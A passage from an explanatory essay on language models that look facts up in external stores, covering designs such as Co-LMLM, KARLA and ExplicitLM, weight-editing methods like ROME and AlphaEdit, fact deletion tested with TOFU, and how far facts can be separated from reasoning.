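An entry in the first design reads (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769). In Co-LMLM, the corresponding entry consists of a vector, the words "August 15, 1769", and a link to the source document. A person who finds this entry cannot tell whose date it is or what happened that day without opening the document.

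Lookups also become harder to check. If the soup robot looked up (Anna, Birth Date) when it needed her address, anyone reading its log would see the mistake. A log from Co-LMLM would instead show several hundred numbers and the returned text. Feldman and colleagues describe the store as readable and auditable, which is fair for the returned values and their sources but not for the requests, so faithfulness is harder to test.

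Feldman and colleagues also trained a variant with readable requests, called LMLM-Asker, which writes a question in English before each lookup. They used the same annotated text. LMLM-Asker took about 29 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2 for Co-LMLM, and did worse than Co-LMLM on all five tests of factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 15.4, below both Co-LMLM at 36.9 and a plain model with no store at 18.6.

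Part of that gap may come from the matching method rather than readability. LMLM-Asker used a general-purpose program to match questions with entries, whereas Co-LMLM learned its matching during training. A system with a matcher trained specifically for English questions might lose much less accuracy, and the experiment seems well worth running for anyone who wants to inspect these systems.

### Accuracy of the second design

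Feldman and colleagues compared three models with 360 million weights, all trained on the same Wikipedia articles. They rebuilt the design with triples for the comparison and improved its annotation, which made it a strong baseline.

| Test | No store | Triples | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
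| SimpleQA Verified (deliberately hard questions) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 |
| T-REx (completing a statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |

The PopQA result is what one would expect if the store supplies facts that the network has not memorised. Wikipedia may mention an obscure person only once or twice, too rarely for a small network to memorise anything about them, but one mention is enough to create an entry in the store. The T-REx score hardly improved, mainly because the model often failed to start a lookup. When the researchers forced a lookup, the score rose to 53.0.

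A version of Co-LMLM that also trained on web pages scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, level with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are older models but far more capable in general. As in the comparison with Llama 2, only Co-LMLM had a database. The test's designers meant it to measure what a model holds in its weights, but Co-LMLM could also look facts up in a database of 240 million entries.

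### Putting documents in front of the model

Developers who want a language model to use outside information more often choose retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages related to the user's request and inserts them before it, and an ordinary model then writes an answer. This method needs no special training and works with almost any collection of documents.

But RAG adds knowledge without removing any from the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain whose customer service agent should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. If the search finds nothing useful, a model with RAG can still answer from its weights. If a model depends on lookups, the lookup should fail instead, and the developer can detect the failure.

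RAG can still be more accurate. In the first paper's comparison of models with 355 million weights, RAG scored 75.8 on T-REx and the lookup model scored 58.7. The researchers suggest that whole passages cover more than triples do. They also note that many T-REx statements overlap with Wikipedia, so a retrieved passage may contain the missing word in its original sentence. On FactScore, the lookup model scored 23.9 and RAG scored 20.1. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the RAG system used OpenAI's ready-made GPT-2, while the lookup model had trained on Wikipedia.

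Feldman and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of two models trained on the same Wikipedia and web text. They gave each model four 100-word passages.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Plain model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

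RAG again scored much higher than Co-LMLM on T-REx, and it also scored higher on TriviaQA, while Co-LMLM did better on obscure subjects and hard questions. Combining the two gave the best score on every test. A developer who wants facts outside the weights has no reason to avoid the combination, because RAG's passages are also outside the weights and people can read them.

### Connecting an existing model to an existing database

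Both Limited Memory designs require training a model from scratch and building a store from its training text. A hospital or library that already maintains a good database will want to use it instead. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) starts from Qwen3, a family of already trained language models, and trains it further to query a database of triples. Its two databases are YAGO, which holds 109 million general facts, and PrimeKG, which holds about 4 million biomedical ones.

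KARLA gives each relation its own token, which makes 99 tokens for YAGO, compared with 8.5 million relation names in the first Limited Memory database. Because the model chooses from a fixed list, it cannot query a relation that doesn't exist. To create training text, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write encyclopedia-style paragraphs from the database with queries in the right places, and made sure that every relation appeared at least 1,000 times. With 100 examples per relation, the models got almost no queries right, but with 1,000, the version with 4 billion weights chose both the correct subject and the correct relation 91.0% of the time on YAGO.

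As in the Limited Memory models, the loss excludes the returned value. But Qwen3 had already memorised many facts, and KARLA is designed to use them. In training, one lookup in ten returns a failure marker instead of a value, which teaches the model to fall back on its weights. The system can then label each fact with its source. The resulting record is useful to readers but is not meant to be complete.

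On PopQA, KARLA raised the score of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, from 16.4 to 78.6. The researchers had first replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles, so this score is not comparable with Co-LMLM's. A form of RAG that gave the same model all the database's facts about the subject reached 54.5. On biographies, Crespin and colleagues' figures show KARLA ahead of this method at only one of four model sizes and slightly behind at the others, although they write that KARLA beats it. KARLA did make more claims at a similar level of accuracy. With the smallest model, it made about 41 per biography, compared with 31 for RAG.

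Much of the PopQA gain depends on a short description of the subject, which the system adds to the question before the model starts. Without these descriptions, the smallest model scored 56.0. The researchers think the descriptions help the model plan a useful query about a subject it may never have come across. A description such as "Italian film director" could also contain the answer to some questions, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

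### A readable memory inside the network

In all these systems, the model stops while another program fetches a fact. *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the store inside the network instead. Each layer can read from a shared bank of one million entries, each a sequence of 16 tokens that a program can turn back into text.

Comparing a query with a million entries at every layer would be slow, so ExplicitLM gives each entry a key made of two halves. Each half comes from its own list of 1,000 half-keys, which allows a million combinations. The network compares each half of its query with the corresponding list, making 2,000 comparisons in all, then keeps a few candidates and picks the closest. The loss combines the usual penalty for bad predictions with a term that rewards close matches between queries and entries, and another that discourages the candidates from all being alike.

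People wrote or selected only a fifth of the entries. These hold facts and stay fixed during training. Training can change the other four fifths, which Yu and colleagues intend for grammar and patterns of association that are hard to state. A program can print these changeable entries as text, but it can do the same with any sequence of tokens, even a meaningless one. These entries are therefore a likely place for the useful but unreadable processing that Drexler's commenter expected.

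The bank clearly helps. After training on 100,000 examples, ExplicitLM chose the right missing item in a fact 80.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a plain network of the same kind. The test used only facts from the fixed entries, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, so it again compares a system that has the facts with one that lacks them.

Yu and colleagues also found that the network had retrieved a relevant entry for 71% of the questions it got right and only 23% of those it got wrong. They take this as proof that retrieval improves the answers, but easy questions might simply produce both good retrievals and good answers. A better test replaced the network's top choice with the best possible entry at two important layers. This raised accuracy by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that most of the remaining errors have other causes. The design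 also requires people to prepare its facts by hand, the same work that slowed the development of expert systems.

### Where lookups fail

Co-LMLM's errors have a different pattern. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of its answers on PopQA and found 45 mistakes. In 32, the model started a lookup in the right place, but the store did not return the answer. In 12, the model never requested the fact it needed. In the remaining one, it retrieved the right answer but did not give it.

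Some wrong retrievals are largely due to ambiguous questions. For "Who is the author of Rage?" the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, but the store returned Bob Woodward, and at least five books have that title. Others are clear errors. For a question about who directed a film called *The Photo*, the store returned a cinematographer, and the model then described a photographic magazine from Québec. The word "photo" probably influenced the query too much, but nobody can confirm this by reading the query, because it is a list of numbers.

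A model trained to look facts up can still fail to look up the one it needs. Asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter, although the name was in the store. Forcing a lookup before the answer fixed this case and 100 others in the full set of 1,399 questions, but it also made 63 correct answers wrong.

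The first design can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model requested the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", but the model wrote "2013" anyway. Readers who see the text without the lookup can't tell that the year didn't come from the database. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors are easy to trace, which is true if the requests are readable and somebody keeps the log and checks it. A simple program could help by flagging every sentence that doesn't use the value the database just returned.

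Annotation errors cause other problems. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check 790 of the annotations behind Co-LMLM, and checked several of the documents by hand. About 76% of the annotations were fully correct. The annotators missed only 19 of the 723 facts in the sample, but each missed fact stayed in the training text as ordinary words, so training still encouraged the model to memorise it. At the same rate, the Wikipedia corpus would contain nearly 6 million unmarked facts. Nobody knows which they are, and reading the store would not reveal them, because an unmarked fact produces no entry.

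Some knowledge does not fit into triples. (Anna, address, 3 Mill Lane) is a natural triple, but "Ring once and wait a full minute, because Anna walks slowly" contains an instruction and a reason, and splitting it into triples would lose the connection between them. Zhao and colleagues limit their first design to facts about named entities and recommend RAG for longer material. Co-LMLM is more flexible because an entry can be any stretch of text, such as "spent nine months with the Abraham Lincoln High School basketball team". KARLA has the strictest format. It needs further training before it can use a new relation, and if a singer has won ten awards, it picks one at random.

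The designs also differ when the store has no answer. In its biographies, the first Limited Memory model received the word "unknown", which the researchers had not trained it to handle, and continued writing. Co-LMLM drops the lookup when no entry scores at least 0.7 and continues as an ordinary language model. This lets it answer some questions that the store does not cover, but it loses the detectable failures that were supposed to distinguish these models from RAG.

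## Changing and deleting a fact, in weights and in an external store

Suppose historians find a letter proving that Napoleon was born in Genoa, not Ajaccio, and developers want to update an AI system to match. A precise edit would change the system's answer however a user words the question. It would also change answers that depend on the birthplace, such as whether Napoleon was born on an island, but not his date of birth or anyone else's birthplace. How hard this is depends on where the system stores the fact.

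### Rewriting the weights

Researchers can change a single fact in a trained network without retraining it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it incomplete statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and added random noise to its representation of the name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original internal values, one position and one layer at a time. Restoring a single middle layer at the end of the name brought back 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward parts.

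ROME therefore edits one feed-forward part, which it treats as a kind of table. The weight matrix W receives a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. It produces a vector Wk, the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To edit Napoleon's birthplace, the program needs a key for him and a new value. It gets the key, k*, by averaging the layer's internal values at the end of his name over a set of short random texts. It finds the value, v*, by searching for a vector that makes "Genoa" likely after "Napoleon was born in" and keeps the model's predictions after "Napoleon is a" roughly the same. The new weights are

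W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now produces. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the method is named after the added matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

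In the two-weight network for Mill Lane, the weights were 2 and 1, Anna's key was (1, 1) and Ben's was (1, −1), and Anna was moving from number 3 to number 5. For these two keys, C is twice the identity matrix, so C⁻¹k* is (½, ½). The gap is 2 and the denominator is 1, so the formula adds 1 to each weight. The new weights, 3 and 2, are the pair that corrected Anna's address and kept Ben's. The calculation uses Ben's key but not his address, because the formula preserves whatever output his key already produces.

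Suppose a third neighbour, Cara, lives at number 2 and has the key (1, 0). No change to the two weights can move Anna without also moving Ben or Cara. The formula gives weights of 2.8 and 2.2, which put Anna at 5, Ben at 0.6 and Cara at 2.8. These weights have the smallest total squared error of any that move Anna to 5, but Ben and Cara now both have the wrong address. A real layer has thousands of inputs instead of two, but a language model stores far more facts than a layer has inputs, so an edit will usually disturb other facts.

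### Tests that gave away the answer

On one of its original tests, ROME made the model produce the new fact 99.8% of the time. Such results were common until Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tried to use editing methods to correct models' real mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing sets and edited each model only on the ones it got wrong. Editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time in the usual tests, but under realistic conditions six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2. One method lowered that average by succeeding only 1.2% of the time, while ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time.

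Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words before the model predicts the next one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" is given "Wilhelm" anyway, and can still get credit for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". Testers also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but this kind of test would have scored only "April 1st". When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

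Models that reason in writing before they answer can override an edit in that reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit to a model that takes both images and text. The edit was meant to make the model identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edited model passed the teacher-forced test almost perfectly, but when it could write freely, it identified the library correctly, rejected the new fact in its reasoning and gave the old answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) questions more generally whether correct outputs under particular prompts show that a model's memory has changed.

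### Consequences that do not follow

ROME changes what the layer produces for the key that represents Napoleon. If a user asks which emperor was born in Ajaccio, the model starts from the key for Ajaccio. The formula is designed to leave the outputs for other keys unchanged, so the model will probably still give the old answer. Two sets of tests, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, check for failures of this kind. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes them as testing whether an edit reaches related facts and facts that take several steps to work out.

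*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences and three other properties. AlphaEdit, a newer method, held up best among those that change weights. After it made a long series of edits to Llama 3.1, the model gave the new fact 69.5% of the time, or 55.5% if the question was reworded, but got only 8.6% of the consequences right.

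Its score on unrelated questions was only 8.4%, but that needs to be compared with a score from before editing. Ren and colleagues report such a baseline for a reasoning model built on Llama, which scored 15.5% before any edits and 8.0% after AlphaEdit's. The edits roughly halved that model's already low score on this test.

### Damage from many edits

A system in use needs constant correction, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. ROME ended with a success rate of 0.1% on all three models. A form of ordinary fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to between 0.4% and 20.4%. In a smaller trial with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, they edited 100 facts in five batches. The first batch of edits worked well initially, but its success rate fell as later batches were added. Later edits to other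 facts could therefore undo the one that moved Napoleon to Genoa, because the weights hold no separate entry for him.

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation. A layer's internal values vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the values by c in some direction, its relative effect there is

R = √n |c| / σ

where n is the number of sample inputs and σ/√n is the typical size of the values in that direction. Suppose the shift is 0.02. Where values are typically around 10, R is 0.002 and the rest of the network will hardly notice. Where they are typically around 0.01, R is 2, and the edit is twice as strong as the signal that was there. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the largest σ was 128 million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, their effects add up.

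The measurements fit this account for some methods. For ROME, the ranking of R over the course of the edits correlated strongly with worse scores (−0.86 to −0.91), but for AlphaEdit there was no clear relationship. The researchers call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

Not every network degrades this way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. With up to 2,000 edits, it found no steady decline in fluency, general ability or unrelated facts. These edits were made all at once, though, and Yang and colleagues had also found that MEMIT did best when it made all its changes in one batch. A developer who can save up corrections for a single update may avoid some of the damage, but the errors stay in place until that update.

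### One fact, several encodings

ROME assumes that a model has one association between Napoleon and Ajaccio and uses it to answer every question about his birthplace. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva reported evidence against this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026). They tested the same facts with several tasks, including open questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and judging whether a statement is true.

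Their first experiment followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages of a model's training. If all formats drew on one shared record, a model that had learned a fact in one format should have it in every other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it did not. For a larger model the figure was 50.3%. A model counted as able to handle a format if it got only a quarter of the facts right in it, so some of the failures may reflect a format that the model had only half learned. But the mismatch remained at the end of training, when 23% of the variation in the model's confidence in the right answer came from particular combinations of fact and format, rather than from either one alone.

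In the second experiment, a program searched for the weights responsible for each combination of fact and format. It looked for a small set of components whose removal would lower accuracy on that combination and little else. In one model, removing the set for a country's official language in one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search favored sets that did not overlap, so the result shows that separate sets exist but not that each one contains everything the model uses.

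An edit aimed at "Napoleon was born in" may therefore leave the model still choosing "Ajaccio" in a multiple-choice question. The old fact can also return when the model reasons in writing. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components specific to a format, direct answers about which country a landmark is in lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy, while answers after written reasoning lost only 12% to 30%, apparently because reasoning also draws on the components for other formats. They did not test edits themselves, but their results suggest that anyone editing a fact should check it in several formats, with and without reasoning.

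### Changing an entry in a store

In a database of triples, the editor replaces (Napoleon, Birthplace, Ajaccio) with (Napoleon, Birthplace, Genoa). No other entry changes, including any that depended on the old birthplace. The store might contain entries like these:

| Entry | What the editor should do |
|---|---|
| (Napoleon, Place of Birth, Ajaccio) | Change it, because it is the same fact under another name |
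| (Ajaccio, Notable Native, Napoleon) | Delete it, because it is the same fact from the other side |
| (Napoleon, Island of Birth, Corsica) | Delete it, because it followed from the old birthplace |
| (Letizia Bonaparte, Location on August 15, 1769, Ajaccio) | Change it, because Napoleon's mother must have been in Genoa |
| (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769) | Keep it, unless the letter gives another date |

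The first Limited Memory database has 8.5 million relation names, so an editor may miss duplicates of a fact stored under different names. Its loose matching helps a model find a fact under an unexpected name, but may also lead it to a copy that the editor missed. Co-LMLM has an entry for every place where the training text marks a fact, so Napoleon's birthplace may have hundreds of entries, each holding the word "Ajaccio" and a vector. An editor could have the network turn "Where was Napoleon born?" into a vector and then list the closest entries, but would still have to decide how far down the list to go.

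Designers can reduce the work by storing only basic facts and deriving the rest when needed. If a rule derives a person's country of birth from their city of birth, correcting the city also corrects the country. The rule must account for dates, because Genoa is in Italy today but was an independent republic in 1769. No such rule can cover every consequence, because inferring some of them, like Letizia's journey, requires the common-sense knowledge that a mother is present at her child's birth.

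The language model also has to draw the right conclusions. After a lookup returns "Genoa", it might continue with "on the island of Corsica", a phrase it learned in training. Ren and colleagues' results show how often such errors can occur. They compared the weight-editing methods with SCR, which keeps each updated fact outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones when a question comes in. On the reasoning model, after the full series of edits, SCR gave the new fact 90% of the time, whatever the wording, and did no harm on unrelated questions. SCR answers more slowly, but it got 45.3% of the consequences right, against 7.6% for AlphaEdit. The model still missed more than half of the consequences, even though the store held the correct facts.

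An external store can also fail to supply the new fact if its matching is too strict. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate module, so unrelated facts stayed completely intact when Yang and colleagues used it to make 1,000 edits. But it supplied the new fact only about 2% of the time, mainly because it often failed to apply an edit when the wording around the question changed.

### Deleting ten invented authors

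Zhao et al. and Feldman et al. tested deleting facts from lookup models instead of replacing them. A developer may have to delete facts when someone invokes a right to privacy. The standard test, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, the testers know exactly where a model's knowledge of them came from. Both groups used the version in which the model first learns about all 200 authors and must then forget ten of them (5%), which account for 200 questions.

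TOFU compares the result with a model trained only on the other 190 authors. It tests for a statistical difference in how the two models behave on questions about the missing ten, and counts a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting. This standard is sensible because a model that has forgotten the ten should behave like one that never trained on them. However, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that the two models are the same, since the test may have missed a difference. A separate score measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

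Zhao and colleagues adapted a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights to use lookups, trained it on the invented authors and put their details in its database. They then deleted the entries for the ten authors to make the model forget them. The model passed the test and kept its other abilities. In comparison, NPO, a method that trains a model away from the unwanted answers, damaged other knowledge. Feldman and colleagues got the same pattern with Co-LMLM. The comparison with NPO is partly loose because Zhao and colleagues left the returned facts out of the probability-based scores, while an ordinary model has to produce those facts itself.

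This is a success for external stores, but in an easy case. The training excluded the returned facts from the loss, so the authors' details were unlikely to get into the weights. Zhao and colleagues checked this by tracking how well the model predicted those details during training. An ordinary model's predictions quickly improved, while the lookup model's stayed poor. The researchers also assumed that the database contained everything the model had learned about the authors, and they knew which entries belonged to which author.

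Deleting Napoleon's birthplace would be harder. Many documents mention it, and if Co-LMLM's annotation programs missed these mentions at the same rate as other facts, about five in every 200 would remain as ordinary words for the network to memorise. The facts that appear most often are therefore the most likely to survive deletion. TOFU cannot test this because each of its fictional authors appears in only 20 questions and nowhere else. After an entry is deleted, a lookup may also return a similar entry instead. If the closest remaining match is the birthplace of Napoleon's brother Joseph, and it scores above the threshold, the model will report that Napoleon was born in Corte.

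### What remains when the store is off

The most direct evidence about completeness is residual knowledge, the facts a model can still produce from its weights without its store. Feldman and colleagues measured it by making Co-LMLM almost unable to produce lookup markers, so that it had to write ordinary text. The PopQA score of the version with 360 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, fell from 46.5 to 13.5. They conclude that the method "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" out of the weights.

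A fall from the model's own earlier score can't establish that. It shows that the model relies on its store, but a model could rely on a store and also have memorised some of the contents. The better comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size that trained on the same text and had every reason to memorise it. Feldman and colleagues' figures allow this for three pairs of models. The two larger pairs, with 360 million weights in each model, scored as follows:

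| Test | Ordinary, Wikipedia | Co-LMLM with store off, Wikipedia | Ordinary, with web text | Co-LMLM with store off, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 9.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 50.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 16.2 |

On PopQA, the lookup model without its store scores only 2.7 points below the ordinary model. Chance could produce a gap nearly that large, since the ordinary model's score has a margin of 1.9 points either way. In the smaller pair, with 135 million weights each, the lookup model scored 15.4 and the ordinary model 15.2.

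This result may count against completeness, because the lookup model seems to have kept most of the facts an ordinary model stores. Alternatively, both models may store few of the facts tested. The PopQA questions used here are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and a small network will have memorised little about them. Both models may be scoring points by guessing common answers, for example when a question asks for somebody's occupation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how well guessing alone scores, using a third model that was never trained on the relevant facts, as TOFU provides for its invented authors.

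TriviaQA with web text is more informative because the ordinary model had clearly learned something there, scoring 18.6 against 9.2 for Co-LMLM without its store. The gap is also large on T-REx in both pairs. These are the best signs in the table that the training kept facts out of the weights, though blocking a lookup where the model would normally make one may also disrupt its writing.

FactScore gives the opposite result. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored 18.7 and the ordinary model 10.0, a difference well beyond chance. Co-LMLM may have memorised more biographies, or it may have made safer claims, which can also raise the score. "He was a politician" is more likely to be right than a claim that gives a date and a constituency, and a model that has learned to leave specifics to its store may make vague statements when it can't look anything up. Counting the claims in each biography and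 sorting them by how specific they are would test this.

Zhao and colleagues' earlier models also gave mixed results. Without their database, all four scored lower than ordinary models on T-REx, but on FactScore two scored higher and two lower. The researchers say the drops support their claim that the model retrieves facts instead of memorising them, but they acknowledge elsewhere that some knowledge remains in the weights.

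Even a model that completely fails to answer questions about a fact may still have it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model lacks from facts that it has but can't recall. It counts a model as having a fact if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts in response to differently worded questions, including reversed ones. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had but could not recall directly.

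Those models are vastly larger than Co-LMLM, which must lack far more facts outright, but the method would still suit it well. Someone who has deleted Napoleon's birthplace could switch the store off, give the model the opening of his Wikipedia article as far as "born in", and see whether it writes "Ajaccio". The check also matters in ordinary use, because Co-LMLM answers from its weights whenever it finds no good match in the store. If the weights retain traces of a deleted fact, the model may still give the old answer.

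### Checking billions of entries

One person working ordinary hours and spending ten seconds on each entry would need over 300 years to read Co-LMLM's 240 million Wikipedia entries, and about 3,000 years to read the larger store of 2.2 billion. Reviewing the entries would take even longer, because the reviewer would have to open a source document for each one.

Checking a sample can show how common errors are. Feldman and colleagues estimate that 76% of their annotations were fully correct, with a margin of about four points either way, which a larger sample would narrow. Most of the mistakes they found were things like marking a phrase that was not really a fact or marking the same fact twice. These would not put a false statement in the store, since each entry copies its words directly from a document.

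Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 240 million entries give a wrong birthplace, through carelessness or tampering. A reviewer would have to check about 720,000 random entries to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them, and finding it would not reveal where the other 999 were. That is a year's work, and in the larger store it would take nine years.

Programs can search more systematically, but how well they do depends on the store's format. KARLA's databases use a short, fixed list of relations, so a program could find everyone listed with two birthplaces, or with a birth date after their death date, in one pass. With millions of relation names, it would first have to work out which ones mean the same thing. In Co-LMLM's store, the relation is only implicit in a vector, so the program would need a language model to interpret each entry from its source,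 and people would then have to check the language model. Co-LMLM's format gave better answers than triples on most of Feldman and colleagues' tests, so developers who choose it for accuracy get a store that is harder to review.

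## How far facts can be separated from reasoning

Keeping facts outside a network is useful only if the network can still reason with what it looks up. The Limited Memory models were too small to show whether it can.

### What a lookup already requires

There is a good argument that facts can never be completely separated from reasoning, because some knowledge has to be in the network from the start. Suppose someone asks whether Napoleon could have met Mozart. To request the right dates, a model must already encode that both were people, that people are born and die, and that two people can meet only while both are alive. It could look these facts up too, but only if something indicated that they were relevant. If every lookup depended on knowledge that itself had to be looked up, the first lookup would never happen. Ryle used a very similar regress against the intellectualists.

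The usual reply is that common knowledge can stay in the network while rare facts are stored outside it. The fact that people die is relevant to millions of questions, but the date of Mozart's death is relevant to very few. On this view, keeping some knowledge in the network doesn't matter much, because nobody will need to correct the statement that people die. For this to work, a network must be able to reason about particular people and places without having memorised facts about them. Training must also store common knowledge separately from rare facts.

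### The same facts under invented names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can reason about things they have never come across. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples, and had language models write more than 6,000 linked pages about them in two versions. One version uses real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto and the University of Toronto, which become Caleb Ardent, Metrovale and the University of Metrovale in the other. The invented version also shifts all dates by a fixed amount but keeps ordinary words such as "university". As a check, the researchers told a model that the names were false and asked it to identify the real subject of each page. They removed every page it got right.

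Facts that a model has memorised can therefore help it only with the real names. The researchers call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P(real names) − P(invented names)

The first task has 1,200 questions that combine two to four facts from different pages, such as who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got these scores, which measure how closely its answers matched the correct ones:

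| What the model received | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the right documents, mixed with irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The last row supports separating facts from reasoning. Once GPT-5-mini had the right documents, it combined facts about strangers as well as it combined facts about famous people. Three other models scored 5 to 10 points higher with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that memorised facts can distract a model from the text it is given.

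The difficulty is in finding the documents. A single search widened the gap between real and invented names for all four models. For GPT-5-mini, it found 56% of the needed documents with real names but only 45% with invented ones. Some of this difference may come from the search program, which indexed the pages with a language model that had itself memorised facts.

In the second task, a model must get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also see the text of each page, it succeeded 52.3% and 30.6% of the time. Across six models, the gap between real and invented names was 15 to 31 points with links alone and 9 to 22 points with page text. The models' written reasoning shows that the advantage with real names came from facts they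 already knew. On its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

This strengthens the argument that lookups require knowledge, because the location of Ghent is a specific fact, unlike the general knowledge that people die. A model without this fact could first look up which country Ghent is in, but that would take an extra step, and the model would need a reason to do so.

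*SynthWorlds* makes a model's memorised facts useless for the task, but the model still has them, and it learned to reason from text full of them. A network that had never memorised such facts might not reason as well, and *SynthWorlds* leaves that question open.

### What grows with size

If facts take up much of a network, one that stores fewer of them could be smaller. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion weights. The paper's fitted lines imply that a model with ten times as many weights scores about 14 points higher on recalling facts, but only about 7 points higher on vocabulary, grammar and meaning. On questions about a passage that the model could read, a model with 9 billion weights scored highest, at 79.6, while the two largest models scored 73.4 and 70.1.

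The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Several of the language tests offer two choices, so even a tiny model gets about half the answers right by guessing, and a large one has less room to improve. Understanding a sentence is also much easier than hard reasoning. Two recent designs allow a more informative comparison because they add storage to a network while keeping the amount of processing about the same.

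### Memory fetched by topic

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these designs, built at Apple. A base network with 160 million weights runs on every text. A separate bank holds another 4.6 billion weights, and the system fetches about 18 million of them to suit the topic.

To organise the bank, a program sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by similarity, then split each group into 16, and so on. A question about Napoleon might lead to a block of weights for history, a smaller block for European history and a still smaller one for the Napoleonic Wars. The three blocks have relative sizes of 256, 64 and 16, so the system fetches 336 units at a time. The whole bank contains

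16 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 4,096 × 16 = 86,016 units

which is 256 times as much. The fetched weights join the base network's feed-forward layers, making them slightly wider.

A rare fact is more likely to survive in a third-level block than in the base network, even though nobody tells the system which facts are rare. The base network's weights change with every training document, so training easily overwrites a fact that appears only a few times. A third-level block changes with only about one document in 4,096, and these documents are about similar things.

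Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block of the same size as the fetched ones, to be used whatever the topic. This makes it possible to separate the benefit of fetching the right weights from the benefit of having more of them:

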